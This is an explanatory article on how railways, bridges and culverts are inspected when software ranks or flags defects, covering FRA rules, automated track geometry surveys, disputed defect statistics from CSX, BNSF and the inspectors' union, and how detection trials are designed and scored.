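# Human inspectors and safety regulation when machines set the priorities for infrastructure inspection

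## How infrastructure is inspected and where machine priorities enter

Infrastructure inspection is the regular examination of railways, roads, bridges, pipelines and similar structures to find damage before it causes an accident. The routine is much the same everywhere. A rule or maintenance plan sets how often to inspect, a qualified inspector compares the structure with written limits, and if it breaches a limit, the owner restricts its use, closes it or repairs it by a set date. On railways, instruments mounted on vehicles have done part of the inspection since the 1970s. Software now sorts much of the data from such instruments, and as a result people visit some places sooner than others. A *machine-generated priority* is a label, score or rank produced by software that determines where people inspect or repair first.

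### The inspection cycle

The Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator for railways in the United States, sorts track into nine classes by maximum speed. Faster classes have tighter limits on the track's condition. Freight trains may run at 60 miles an hour on Class 4 track, 40 on Class 3 and 10 on Class 1. The railroad chooses the class of each stretch, according to the agency's *Track* page, and must then keep the track within the limits for that class.

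The Code of Federal Regulations requires a visual inspection of Class 4 and 5 track twice a week, with at least one calendar day between visits. The inspector walks the line or rides it in a vehicle, slowing to 5 miles an hour over turnouts, where one track branches from another. Inspectors must also check every turnout on foot at least once a month and carry out a special inspection after a flood, fire or severe storm. An inspector who finds a defect, meaning a condition that breaches a safety limit, must start remedial action immediately.

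The railroad must then repair the defect, slow the trains or take the track out of use. Slowing the trains is an option because the Code of Federal Regulations sets speed limits by track class. Track that fails the requirements for its class drops to the next lowest class whose requirements it meets in full, and trains may keep running at that class's lower speed limit.

Other assets follow the same cycle with different remedies. Federal standards call for a routine inspection of most American highway bridges about every two years. Inspectors rate the deck, the main structure and the supports on a numerical scale, and if the result is bad enough, the owner posts a weight limit or closes the bridge. Nobody can see a buried pipeline, so the operator sends an instrumented device, known as a pig, through the pipe to measure dents and lost metal, and then digs where the data look worst. The operator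 can lower the pressure until the repair, much as a railroad slows its trains. Pipeline inspection has therefore long followed the order that railways are now moving towards, in which a machine takes measurements first and people then check the places on its list.

### One wide-gauge finding, from sensor to repair

*Human-Automation Teaming in Track Inspection* (France-Peterson, Multer and Melnik, 2023), a study for the American regulator, divides inspection into four tasks: data collection, data analysis, decision making and action. The share of a task that machines do is its "level of automation", and a railroad can automate one task heavily while leaving the next entirely to people.

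Take gauge, the distance between the two rails. If the gauge grows too wide, a wheel can drop between them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Gage* section fixes where to measure, five-eighths of an inch below the top of the rail head, and sets these upper limits:

| Class of track | Widest permitted gauge |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 4 ft 9½ in |
| 2 and 3 | 4 ft 9¾ in |
| 1 | 4 ft 10 in |

Suppose that worn fastenings on a stretch of Class 4 track have let the rails spread to 4 feet 9⅝ inches.

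*Collecting the data.* An ordinary freight train carries a track geometry measurement system (TGMS), a set of instruments that record the gauge, alignment, level and twist of the track under the moving train. The train's weight matters because loose rails may spread only under load. The system also records its position, but France-Peterson and colleagues note that field staff have struggled to find the places machines had reported because satellite positioning was poor.

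To analyse the reading, software compares it with the Class 4 limit and reports an "exception", the trade's word for a machine finding. The gauge is too wide for Class 4 but acceptable for Class 3, so the software can add the label "one-class drop", which is the simplest form of machine-generated priority. A gauge of 4 feet 9⅞ inches would have met only the Class 1 limit. The label would then have been "three-class drop", and freight trains would have had to slow from 60 miles an hour to 10.

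Someone still has to check the exception, because it may be false. On some railroads an analyst first compares it with the recorded data at a desk, while on others it goes straight to the field. A TGMS passing over a frog, the part of a turnout where one rail crosses another, can record wide gauge that does not exist, and France-Peterson and colleagues mention that even a leaf blowing past a sensor can look like an exception. Small excesses are also doubtful because measurements vary between runs. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), would allow repeated runs over the same spot to differ by up to an eighth of an inch. The example exceeds its limit by that much, so a second pass might well show legal track. An inspector at the site measures again and must allow for any extra movement under a train. In terms of the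 four tasks, this visit is a second round of data collection.

*Deciding.* A qualified person confirms the defect and chooses among repair, a lower speed and closure.

*Acting.* That person calls the dispatcher, who imposes a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. A crew pulls the rails back to gauge, replaces the fastenings and logs the work. The next survey shows whether the repair has held.

A staffed geometry car shortens this process because its crew can stop and measure on the spot. The unstaffed system covers far more track without taking it out of service, but someone has to go to the site later to check what it finds. With either system, people still made the decisions and acted on them when France-Peterson and colleagues did their research in 2020 and 2021. They knew of no system that imposed a speed limit by itself.

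### Three kinds of machine output

The wide-gauge exception came from comparing a measurement with a fixed limit. Much of what the industry calls automated track inspection works this way, without machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Freight Rail Automation* (2026) treats "automated track inspection" and "track geometry measurement system" as synonyms, and dates the regulator's first use of the technology to 1974. In its 2024 proposal, the Federal Railroad Administration listed visual systems based on machine learning as a separate technology.

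The software is still not trivial, because each supplier has its own, often proprietary, way of turning raw sensor signals into geometry (Al-Nazer, Raslear and colleagues, *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems*, 2017). But anyone can check the result with a measuring tool and look up the limit. The software also has to be updated when limits change. On 28 May 2026 the regulator removed the "runoff" limit from the surface requirements for Classes 1 to 5 (Federal Railroad Administration, *Track and Structures Technical Bulletin T-26-01, Final Rule*, 2026), so a system still programmed with the old list would report breaches of a rule that no longer exists.

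American track standards cover 21 categories of defect in four areas: the roadbed, the geometry, the track structure, and appliances and related devices. A TGMS addresses only geometry. The regulator wrote in 2024 that the technology is "not a substitute for visual track inspections". The Association of American Railroads concedes in its *ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025), written to win permission for fewer visual inspections, that people are the best judges of vegetation, frogs and turnouts.

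A second kind of output comes from a model that has learned to recognise defects in images. The Volpe Center's *The Track Inspection and Maintenance Process* (2021) describes machine vision as computers examining images and alerting a person to review them. But many visible defects are not defined by a measurement. An expert told France-Peterson and colleagues that inspectors class a wooden tie as good or bad by eye and disagree with one another, so a model trained on such judgements has no firm standard to meet.

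A German project on trains rather than track illustrates the boundary between the two kinds. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes Deutsche Bahn's work to photograph the undersides of high-speed trains. Conventional image processing typically handles parts that are out of position or the wrong size. Dents, cracks and tears are harder to detect, and because nearly all the photographs show sound equipment, the engineers could not collect enough examples of damage to teach a model what each kind looks like. One solution is anomaly detection. A neural network extracts features from images of normal parts, and software estimates how those features are distributed. Each new image is then scored by its distance from that distribution. A torn cable scores high, but so might an undamaged cable of an unfamiliar make, because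 the score measures how unusual the image is. Somebody has to choose the score above which an image is treated as suspect.

The third kind is a forecast or a risk score, which ranks assets. If successive surveys show the gauge at one spot widening by a sixteenth of an inch a month, software can estimate when it will cross the limit. A risk score also weights the chance of failure by the harm it would do, so a mediocre bridge on a busy road may outrank a worse one on a farm track. Railroads hope to use these methods to move from "find and fix" to "predict and prevent", in the phrases of France-Peterson and colleagues. They found that railroads mostly used regression, a standard statistical method for fitting trends, and that the predictions were not always accurate. Such a ranking can put an asset with no defect at the top of the list. Ranking an asset near the bottom is more worrying if it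 means that nobody inspects it.

Measurements, images and forecasts differ most in how a person can catch an error in them. An inspector can check a disputed measurement in one visit with a gauge. Checking a disputed image takes one qualified opinion, perhaps two. No single visit can confirm a forecast that a bridge will last ten more years, and if the owner repairs the bridge early, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

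### Counting the errors

Any inspector, human or machine, can find a defect, miss one, correctly pass sound infrastructure, or report a defect that isn't there. In a hypothetical example, a machine surveys 1,000 short sections of track, 20 of which have a defect.

| | Defect present | No defect present |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported** | Correct finding: 15 | False alarm: 10 |
| **Not reported** | Missed defect: 5 | Correct silence: 970 |

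*Sensitivity* is the share of real defects that the machine reports, here 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. A *false alarm* is a report of a defect that does not exist, and a *missed defect* is a real defect that the machine does not report. False alarms can be measured as a share of sound sections or as a share of reports, and the two are easily confused. This machine raised a false alarm on about 1 per cent of the sound sections (10 of 980), but 40 per cent of its reports (10 of 25) sent somebody out unnecessarily. The figures differ so much because defects are rare, and the gap widens as the track improves.

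The owner can usually trade missed defects against false alarms. If the software had reported every gauge above 4 feet 9⅜ inches, it would have missed fewer wide spots but raised more false alarms. France-Peterson and colleagues suggest that a railroad can tolerate more misses where a second inspection will soon check the same track, and should otherwise accept more false alarms.

False alarms are easier to find than missed defects. A crew sent to the 25 reported places will discover all 10 false alarms but none of the 5 missed defects, so a railroad may know its false-alarm rate precisely without knowing its sensitivity. To count misses, someone must search where the machine reported nothing. Al-Nazer and colleagues hired an independent consultant to do this by examining the test track before and after the inspection runs.

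### Owner, inspector and regulator

Legal responsibility rests with the *duty holder*, usually the owner or operator of the asset. In the United States, railroads employ their own track inspectors and decide who is qualified, within federal minimums for training and experience; the government does not certify inspectors individually. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) mostly checks the railroads' own inspections. It has just over 80 track inspectors for the whole country, and states employ others. FRA guidance (2020) directs the federal inspectors to examine a railroad's inspection records as well as its track. The agency also runs its own geometry cars over more than 150,000 miles of track a year.

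A fixed rule, one of two ways regulators can frame the duty to inspect, prescribes the act itself, such as inspecting a track twice a week. Compliance is easy to verify because the regulator only has to check whether the inspection took place, but a railroad with a better method must still follow the old one unless it gets permission to change. For example, American railroads may run as many automated surveys as they like without asking, but they needed a waiver, granted by the regulator in December 2025, to reduce visual inspections in return.

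The other style sets a goal and leaves the method to the duty holder. European Union Regulation 402/2013, which Walter and Hegemann had to satisfy, requires a company planning a safety-relevant change to a railway to define the system, list its foreseeable hazards, and show that the risk from each is acceptable. The company can show this by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. This style accommodates new technology more easily, but somebody must judge whether the company's argument is sound, which is harder than reading a logbook.

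In practice, regulations combine fixed schedules with performance targets. The same American regulations that set the number of weekly visits also limit broken rails from certain internal flaws to 0.1 per mile per year on Class 4 and 5 track. The railroad must test the rail often enough to stay under that limit, and the regulations also set maximum intervals between tests. If it exceeds the limit two years in a row, it must test the worst-affected area more often or reduce the track there to Class 2. According to the Congressional Research Service, one bill in Congress, the Secure Tracks Act, would write minimum frequencies for visual and automated inspections into statute, while another, the BUILD America 250 Act, would have the Secretary of Transportation consider performance objectives when issuing new or revised rail safety rules.

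## Dividing the work between machine and inspector

A railroad that is free to choose its inspection methods must still decide which tasks to give to instruments and which to leave with people. The simplest policy is to automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to staff. France-Peterson and colleagues call this technology-centred design and describe it as the American rail industry's usual approach. Its weakness is that the leftover tasks may not form a sensible job. The researchers recommend human-centred design, which starts from the work and the people who do it, and set out a five-step procedure.

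### The five steps

Before assigning work to the machine or the inspector, the designer breaks inspection into tasks, notes which ones depend on one another and identifies what makes each one hard. This description must cover unusual work, such as the inspection after a flood, as well as the weekly routine. It must also cover both finding defects that need an immediate response and collecting data for planning maintenance, because a monthly survey may be frequent enough for planning but far too infrequent to catch a broken bolt in time.

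The second step is to identify the possible roles for people and machines in each task, including supporting roles. In the search for cracks inside rails, for example, a vehicle with ultrasonic equipment scans the track and marks suspect places, and a person then checks them with a handheld unit, which may be more accurate. The third step is to compare the drawbacks of each arrangement. Unstaffed surveys require later site visits, and people who see only the machine's alerts may lose touch with the details of the work and struggle to take over when the machine fails.

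In step four the designer turns the preferred arrangement into requirements for what each person must be able to observe about the machine, predict about it and direct it to do. For an analyst in an office, that might mean access to the full record of measurements, a warning when a sensor is faulty and the power to order a second survey. The last step is to put the arrangement into use and assess it. France-Peterson and colleagues suggest looking for sudden peaks in workload, frequent interruptions, and people who are responsible for a decision but have no authority over it. A supervisor who answers for the safety of a line but cannot overrule the software's assessment of it would be in that position.

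The researchers applied only the first three steps to track, because the other two depend on the particular technology. They based the procedure on research literature and interviews with experts and did not test it on a railroad, so their study offers no evidence that it reduces missed defects. The argument for following the procedure early is mostly about cost. Once a railroad has bought a system with a confusing screen, training can reduce the errors but will not remove them.

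### A different level of automation for each task

This table summarizes France-Peterson and colleagues' examples of low, medium and high automation in each of the four inspection tasks. An asterisk marks examples that were hypothetical when they wrote.

| Task | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Cameras send every image to a person | Software highlights readings over a limit, and the operator can still see the rest | Staff hear from the system only when it reports an exception |
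| Analysing | A chart shows several measurements together | An analyst sets a threshold and software lists the places beyond it | Software applies preset limits and alerts staff |
| Deciding | Software labels a defect "two-class drop" | Software proposes a speed limit for a supervisor to approve* | Software chooses the speed limit* |
| Acting | An inspector phones the dispatcher | Software messages the dispatcher after a supervisor approves* | Software messages the dispatcher unprompted* |

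An unstaffed geometry survey can be highly automated in the first two rows and much less so in the last two. The rows affect each other, though. An analyst who receives only the exceptions cannot notice a suspicious run of readings just inside the limit, so heavily automating collection limits what a person can contribute to analysis.

Levels of automation also do not describe where people are or when they check a finding, which is the main difference between a staffed geometry car and an unstaffed one. Regulators can also restrict the level. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) required a trained and qualified person to review all the geometry data in its waiver decision, which rules out fully automatic analysis for railroads that use the waiver.

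Instruments measure geometry well and cover a great deal of track without delaying trains, which is the best argument for automating whatever the technology allows. But doing so shifts the inspector's job from looking for defects to checking a list, possibly over a larger territory. Some of what inspectors do now would not appear on a list of tasks, such as sometimes noticing that several conditions, each within its limit, are dangerous together. Roy Morrison, safety director of the track inspectors' union, told the Associated Press that an inspector who travels a line twice a week will often sense that something is wrong before knowing what it is. His comments appear in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*.

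Norfolk Southern, a large freight railroad, gave the regulator evidence on the other side. It said that during an 18-month test with fewer routine inspections, conditions that the automated system cannot detect also improved, because inspectors had more time for them. This is the railroad's own account, but the explanation is plausible as long as the railroad uses the freed hours for inspection rather than to cut staff.

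Railroads that are allowed to cut visual inspections may choose not to. According to the union, the waiver has covered Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, since 2 August 2026. At the end of October, the railroad told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated surveys only as a supplement.

### Which method finds which defect

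No combination of existing technologies could detect every defect covered by the federal track standards, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress. The table below shows which of the main methods can detect each main type of defect, based on that report and on France-Peterson and colleagues. "Indirect" means the instrument can record the movement a defect causes but not the defect itself.

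| Type of defect | Visual inspection | Geometry system | Ultrasonic testing | Cameras and machine vision | Ground-penetrating radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Partly: obvious faults, or by hand measurement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Internal rail flaws | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fastenings | Yes | Indirect | No | Partly: missing or displaced parts | No |
| Ties | Yes, by judgement | Indirect | No | Partly: visible decay and splits | No |
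| Switches | Yes, on foot | Partly: geometry of the route the train takes | Partly: flaws in the rail | Partly | No |
| Drainage and ballast | Yes, at the surface | Indirect | No | Partly, at the surface | Partly: faults below the surface |
| Vegetation | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

People cannot see a crack inside a rail, so transit systems, like railroads, depend on instruments to find one. Of the 14 agencies that told a National Academies survey how they found their rail defects, ten found most of them by ultrasonic testing. Only two relied mainly on track inspectors.

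"Partly" in the camera column reflects doubts about reliability as well as coverage. In 2023 the Federal Railroad Administration wrote that nobody had yet proved that newer systems such as machine vision and ground-penetrating radar were as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections.

Railroads and unions disagree most about the "indirect" entries. The Association of American Railroads, the railroads' trade group, argues in *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* that defects in ballast, ties and spikes typically show up in the geometry too. It reasons that ties exist to hold the rails in place, so if the rails are in place, the ties are doing their job. That is a fair account of how track works, but changes in geometry give a late warning. A tie can rot for a long time before the gauge widens, and once the remaining sound ties start to give way, the next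 survey may be weeks off. An inspector could have reported the rot at any point. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, raised a related concern after an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track at Joplin, Montana, in September 2021. A letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) opposing the waiver cites the board's investigation as a warning against relying too heavily on automated inspection.

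An inspection method also misses any defects on track where it isn't used. The waiver calls for monthly geometry surveys of main tracks and sidings but exempts crossovers and the diverging routes of turnouts, which people have to inspect anyway.

### CSX's counts for April 2026

CSX, another large freight railroad, told the regulator in 2026 that it would start using the waiver on 1 July, on 40 subdivisions with 4,516 miles of track. The inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), published some of the railroad's April figures in *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026).

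| | Visual inspection | Automated surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Miles inspected | 56,989 | 26,730 |
| Defects reported | 252 | 60 |
| Geometry defects among them | 0 | 60 |
| Defects per 100 miles | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The first three rows are from a summary by the union, which opposes the waiver. The union probably took the counts from CSX's notification, because the Federal Railroad Administration requires a railroad to submit the previous month's visual and automated inspection records with its notification. Anyone relying on the counts should check them against that filing. The waiver's docket is FRA-2025-0059, where the regulator has also promised to publish the railroads' monthly reports.

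On these numbers, inspectors reported twice as many defects per mile as the machines. All 60 automated findings concern geometry and none of the 252 visual findings do, so the inspectors and machines were doing different jobs. Neither the inspectors' higher rate nor their lack of geometry findings shows whether they are better or worse than the machines at finding defects.

Miles inspected are also a poor denominator, because inspecting the same track more often lowers the number of defects found per mile. If both totals refer to the same 4,516 miles of track, inspectors covered it nearly 13 times in the month and the machines about six times. Suppose 100 miles of track contain ten defects and a perfect machine finds them all on its first run, a rate of ten per 100 miles. If crews repair all ten and the machine makes four more runs over the sound track, the rate falls to two per 100 miles,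 although the machine has missed nothing.

If a survey finds wide gauge on Monday and a crew repairs it, an inspector who comes on Thursday has nothing to report. Inspectors may therefore have recorded no wide gauge partly because the machines had often already been over the track. They may also have missed some, since a rail that spreads only under a train looks normal to somebody on foot. Inspectors who did see wide gauge may have logged the bad ties that caused it instead.

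The totals also include unconfirmed findings and defects of unequal weight. According to the union, railroad officials said inspectors could not locate 33 per cent of the automated findings on site. The union also credits inspectors with one multiclass drop defect and no geometry defects, but the regulator's waiver defines a multiclass drop as a geometry condition. The defect credited to inspectors may have been a tie defect, because tie requirements also vary with track class.

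In April, when both methods were used frequently, each reported defects that the other did not. The waiver had not yet taken effect at CSX, so the figures cannot show what happens when visual inspections fall to once a week.

The objections to ranking CSX's counts also apply to raw totals that favor human inspectors. BMWED (2026) cited such totals in June 2026, pointing out that human inspectors had found far more defects than automated surveys in the first month of waiver data.

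### Where the 26 per cent and 4.54 claims come from

The union's best-known figure is that automated inspection can detect "only 26% of all track related defects". BMWED adds that only a human being can detect the other 74 per cent. The figure could refer to the types of defect on a list or to the actual defects on the track. An older BMWED page makes it fairly clear that it refers to types, because it gives the share as a quarter of the defects that the regulator identifies in its track safety standards. The figure also varies slightly between sources. SMART-TD's *Fewer eyes mean more derailments*, from another rail union, reports that BMWED's president told a congressional hearing that automated inspection misses 73 per cent.

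A rough check gives a similar answer. The regulator's 2023 report names five geometry conditions (gauge, cross-level, warp, alignment and profile). If each is one of the 21 categories of defect in the standards, geometry systems cover 24 per cent of them. A list with finer categories could easily give 26 per cent.

The first half of the claim is about right for types of defect and geometry systems, but it doesn't hold for individual defects. Of the 312 defects that CSX reported in April, 60 (19 per cent) were geometry defects, and the share would be different on another railroad or in another month. The second half is wrong as it stands, because ultrasonic testing finds rail flaws that no human can see. The share of defect types is also a poor guide to danger, because some types may cause far more derailments than others.

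The railroads' figures show a larger gap, with 4.54 defects per 100 miles against 0.01 found by people. According to the Associated Press story in The Hill, the comparison comes from BNSF, which runs one of the largest American rail networks and was arguing with the regulator over whether its test should continue. BNSF was comparing rates of geometry defects. The 0.01 is the rate for manual inspection over two years. The 4.54 is the combined rate for automated surveys and reduced visual inspections on the section of railroad where BNSF was running its test.

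The 4.54 figure comes from a combination of methods on a test section, and the story does not state that the manual figure of 0.01 came from the same section, so the two do not show that a machine found 454 times as many defects as a person on the same track. Neither figure measures how many defects were there to find. The CSX counts have the same problems, but they are consistent with the low manual figure. At 0.01 per 100 miles, CSX's inspectors would have reported about six geometry defects in April, and they reported none. But CSX's automated surveys found only 0.22 per 100 miles, about a twentieth of BNSF's figure. BNSF's figure could be higher because its track was worse, had been surveyed less often before, or was judged by a broader definition of a defect.

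BNSF's rate is also more than twice the 2.0 defects per 100 miles that the waiver allows, which suggests that the rate includes either early months, before repairs took effect, or conditions that the waiver leaves out. BNSF's filings in dockets FRA-2018-0091 (the test) and FRA-2020-0064 (the waiver that followed) would show which.

The railroads can defend the narrower claim that frequent instrument surveys find far more geometry defects than people do by eye. The union does not really dispute this. Its president, Tony Cardwell, called the technology "a glorified tape measure", and measuring at train speed is a good way to check geometry.

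### Bridges and culverts

Bridge owners can use a drone to photograph tall piers, bearings and the underside of a deck without a lift truck or a lane closure. Software can mark likely cracks, rust and broken concrete in the pictures and compare them with last year's. An inspector can scrape dirt off a weld, tap concrete to hear whether it is hollow and try a loose bolt by hand, which a drone with an ordinary camera cannot do.

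American rules reflect that limit. The National Bridge Inspection Standards, the federal regulations for highway bridges, require hands-on inspection, normally at least every two years, of steel members in tension whose failure could bring down part or all of the bridge. "Hands-on" means within arm's length. Drone photographs can help inspectors prepare, but they do not replace the visit. The work is therefore divided by component, so on the same bridge a drone might do most of the visual inspection of a concrete pier while an inspector in a lift examines the steel.

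The case for sending a machine is stronger for culverts, the drainage pipes that run under roads, railways and canals, because the people who inspect them enter dark, wet and badly ventilated spaces. Turkar, Dighe and Dantu (2025), in *Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal*, sent a four-legged robot through a culvert 66 metres long and 1.2 metres wide. The robot took pictures at intervals, and GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, marked regions that looked unusual and gave reasons. The robot then moved and aimed a sharper camera at each region to take a close-up. Staff of the New York Canal Corporation agreed with 61.4 per cent of the initial proposals and 80 per cent of the assessments after the close-ups.

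The improvement suggests that a second, closer look is worthwhile, whether a person or a machine takes it. But agreement about the regions the model marked measures only false alarms, not the defects it missed, and the result comes from one culvert. Of the four tasks, the robot automated collection and the first round of analysis. People still had to judge the findings and decide what to repair.

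### Questions to settle before moving a task

France-Peterson and colleagues end with several pages of questions for designers. The following list adapts those questions to the cases above. An owner should be able to answer each question in writing before reducing any inspection.

- What does the present inspection find, including things that nobody sent the inspector to look for? Past inspection records will answer part of this. Inspectors will have to supply the rest.
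- Which method will look for each of those defects after the change, how often, and on which tracks? BMWED says that BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles in the first month of waiver data, so the plan also needs an answer for surveys that do not happen.
- If the machine detects a fault only indirectly, how far can the fault develop between surveys?
- Will the person who reviews the data see the whole record or only the exceptions?
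- Who can slow or stop trains when a finding arrives at two in the morning, and does that person also bear the responsibility?
- How many findings will arrive in the first months? A new system may report a backlog of old faults faster than crews can check them.
- Who takes over when the only trained analyst is ill or on holiday? France-Peterson and colleagues heard from railroads that this was a real worry.
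- What will inspectors do with the hours they no longer spend on routine visits? If the case for the change depends on closer attention to switches, the roster should show those inspections.

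## Testing how well people and machines find defects

CSX's April counts could not show whether inspectors or machines were better at finding defects, because nobody knew how many defects there were. A detection trial solves that problem by placing known defects among sound material. People or machines inspect all of it, and the organisers compare their reports with the known defects. The main result is the *probability of detection*, the chance of finding a defect of a given type and size under stated conditions.

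### How to run a detection trial

Suppose a railroad wants to test cameras that look for cracks in joint bars, the steel plates that bolt two rails together end to end. It must first list which part of the bar the cameras have to check, the shortest crack they have to find, and the train speeds and light in which they have to find it. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which publishes guidance on testing inspection methods for nuclear plants, also starts with such a list. Under ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), a result holds only within the range of defects and conditions listed.

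The railroad then chooses crack sizes. Most of the cracks should be near the length at which detection becomes uncertain. If every crack is four inches long, almost any system will find them all, and the trial won't measure how well a system finds half-inch cracks.

Next, the railroad needs bars whose condition it knows for certain. It can collect cracked bars from scrapped track or make its own. For a trial at Purdue University, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) grew some cracks by repeatedly loading steel in a laboratory and cut others with an electrical-discharge wire, as they describe in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*. Somebody should confirm each crack by a better method than the one being tested, if necessary by cutting the bar open afterwards. Confirming cracks is harder on track in service, which is why Al-Nazer and colleagues needed an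 independent consultant. Whoever checks the bars should not see the machine's reports first, because they would then look hardest where the machine reported something.

The trial also needs plenty of uncracked bars, preferably more of them than cracked ones. Otherwise a system that reports every bar as cracked would get a perfect score.

If the supplier trained its software on photographs of the same bars, the trial will mostly test what the software has memorised. Dividing the photographs at random does not prevent this, since one picture of a bar can end up in the training set and another in the test set. Dividing them by location, so that no stretch of track supplies both training and test pictures, is safer. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), also known as Recommended Practice 13, distinguishes three sets of data. Developers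 train the model on one set, monitor its progress on another, and leave the third untouched for the final trial. They should also fix the alarm threshold before that trial, because adjusting it after seeing the answers can make the system look better than it is.

The trial should be blind, meaning that nobody who operates the system or interprets its output knows where the cracks are. To keep it blind, ENIQ advises organisers to cover the identification marks on test pieces, lock up the pieces and their drawings, supervise the trial continuously and stop data from leaving the site, taking special care with equipment that can store data. Organisers cannot use pieces in a blind trial if staff have already practised on them.

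The railroad also needs scoring rules, preferably written in advance, for how close a report must be to a crack to count as a detection and how to treat several reports of the same crack. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) counted only one report per flaw as a detection and discarded the repeats. Counting the repeats as false alarms would have raised the false-alarm figure for the same output.

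Finally, the railroad plots the share of cracks found against crack length and fits a curve. A common choice is the log-odds model, whose simplest form is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *a*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *a* is the length of the crack, and the data determine *b*₀ and *b*₁. If *b*₁ is positive, the curve rises from near zero for tiny cracks towards one for long ones. Engineers usually read off the length at which *p* reaches 50 per cent, written *a*₅₀, and the length at which it reaches 90 per cent, *a*₉₀. They also want a confidence bound around the curve, because with few cracks the fitted line could easily be wrong.

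### The 29-out-of-29 calculation

A simpler trial uses defects of about one size and a pass mark. The usual aim is to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system finds at least 90 per cent of them. If the true figure were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of finding two cracks in a row would be 0.9 × 0.9, and the chance of finding 29 in a row would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A system that detects 90 per cent of cracks or fewer would find 29 out of 29 less than once in twenty attempts, so a perfect score supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the system's detection rate is above 90 per cent. Twenty-eight cracks are too few, because a system with a 90 per cent detection rate would find them all with a probability of 0.9²⁸, or about 0.052, which is just above the 0.05 threshold.

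A trial that allows one miss needs 46 cracks, and one that allows two needs 61. The railroad has to choose the number of cracks beforehand. If it starts with 29, misses one and adds another 17, it gets a second chance to pass, so the confidence is lower than it appears.

Good systems can also fail small trials. A system with a true detection rate of 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of finding 29 cracks in a row, so a failure may reflect only the trial's small size.

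The calculation assumes 29 independent chances to fail. Running a train past the same crack 29 times does not provide them, because whatever makes the crack easy or hard to see is the same on every pass. A perfect score also does not measure false alarms, but the same arithmetic works for sound bars. To support a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a system must pass 299 sound bars without a false alarm. Sound bars are cheap, so there is little reason to leave this test out of a trial.

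### How often bridge inspectors miss cracks

Two American bridge trials show why it is a mistake to treat an inspector's findings as the correct answer when comparing a machine with visual inspection, as people often do.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) was the first comprehensive study of the subject since the agency's national bridge inspection programme began in 1971. In the study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges in Virginia and Pennsylvania. Everyone had the same tools, and observers recorded how they worked.

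Six of the tasks were routine inspections. Between them, the inspectors gave each main part of a bridge an average of four or five different ratings. The researchers used a statistical model to predict that 68 per cent of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95 per cent within two. Two inspectors can therefore differ by several points on the same deck without either being unusual.

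Inspectors often got the wrong result even when they inspected closely. Only 3.9 per cent of weld inspections correctly identified the crack indications, according to the Federal Highway Administration's summary of the study. In another task, teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had split into layers below the surface, and only 6 of 22 came within five percentage points of the correct figure.

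The Purdue trial focused on fatigue cracks, which grow in steel under repeated traffic loads. Campbell and colleagues built a steel frame shaped like a two-span bridge and hung test pieces from it about 25 feet above the ground. Inspectors worked from a lift, with braces in their way and a timber deck shading the steel. Thirty inspectors from state and federal agencies and private firms each examined 147 painted pieces containing 70 cracks, taking just over four hours on average.

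| | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks found, out of 70 | 46 (65%) | 22 (31%) | 60 (86%) |
| False alarms | 90 | 14 | 268 |

On these averages, about two-thirds of an inspector's reports were wrong. The scoring was strict, because the researchers counted a "possible" crack marked for further testing as a false alarm if no crack was there. On a real bridge, the further test would have cleared it, at some cost. Surprisingly, inspectors who raised more false alarms did not find more cracks, so inspectors differed in skill, not just in caution.

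Longer cracks were easier to find, though not by much. Inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding a 1-inch crack and a 90 per cent chance of finding a 5½-inch crack. The second figure is a slight extrapolation, because the longest crack in the trial was 5⅜ inches, and the results were too scattered for a 95 per cent confidence bound. Three inspectors did no better on long cracks than on short ones. Excluding them from the calculation lowers the 90 per cent length to 4½ inches, but a bridge owner can do this only if it can identify such inspectors.

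Whether inspectors found a crack depended on its position as well as its length. None of the 30 inspectors found a 3¼-inch crack beside a weld, while 23 of them found a half-inch crack at a rivet hole. A single detection rate for all cracks hides this difference, and would hide it for a machine too.

Campbell and colleagues dropped two other parts of the trial after 11 inspectors had taken part. In one, inspectors looking up from the ground found 4 per cent of the cracks, though the structure completely hid some of them. In the other, inspectors working close up found 11 per cent of the cracks on unpainted weathering steel, which forms a protective layer of rust. That figure is probably too low for bridges in use, because rust had grown over the test cracks and no traffic was flexing the steel to reopen them.

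The main figure of 65 per cent could be higher or lower on a working bridge. The inspectors knew the test course had cracks in it, and they met more cracks in four hours than most of them had seen in their careers. People tend to miss things more often when those things are rare. On the other hand, inspectors on a real bridge have clues that the frame lacked, such as which parts carry the most load. The test conditions are less likely to explain the wide spread between inspectors, since all 30 followed the same instructions and saw the same pieces in the same order.

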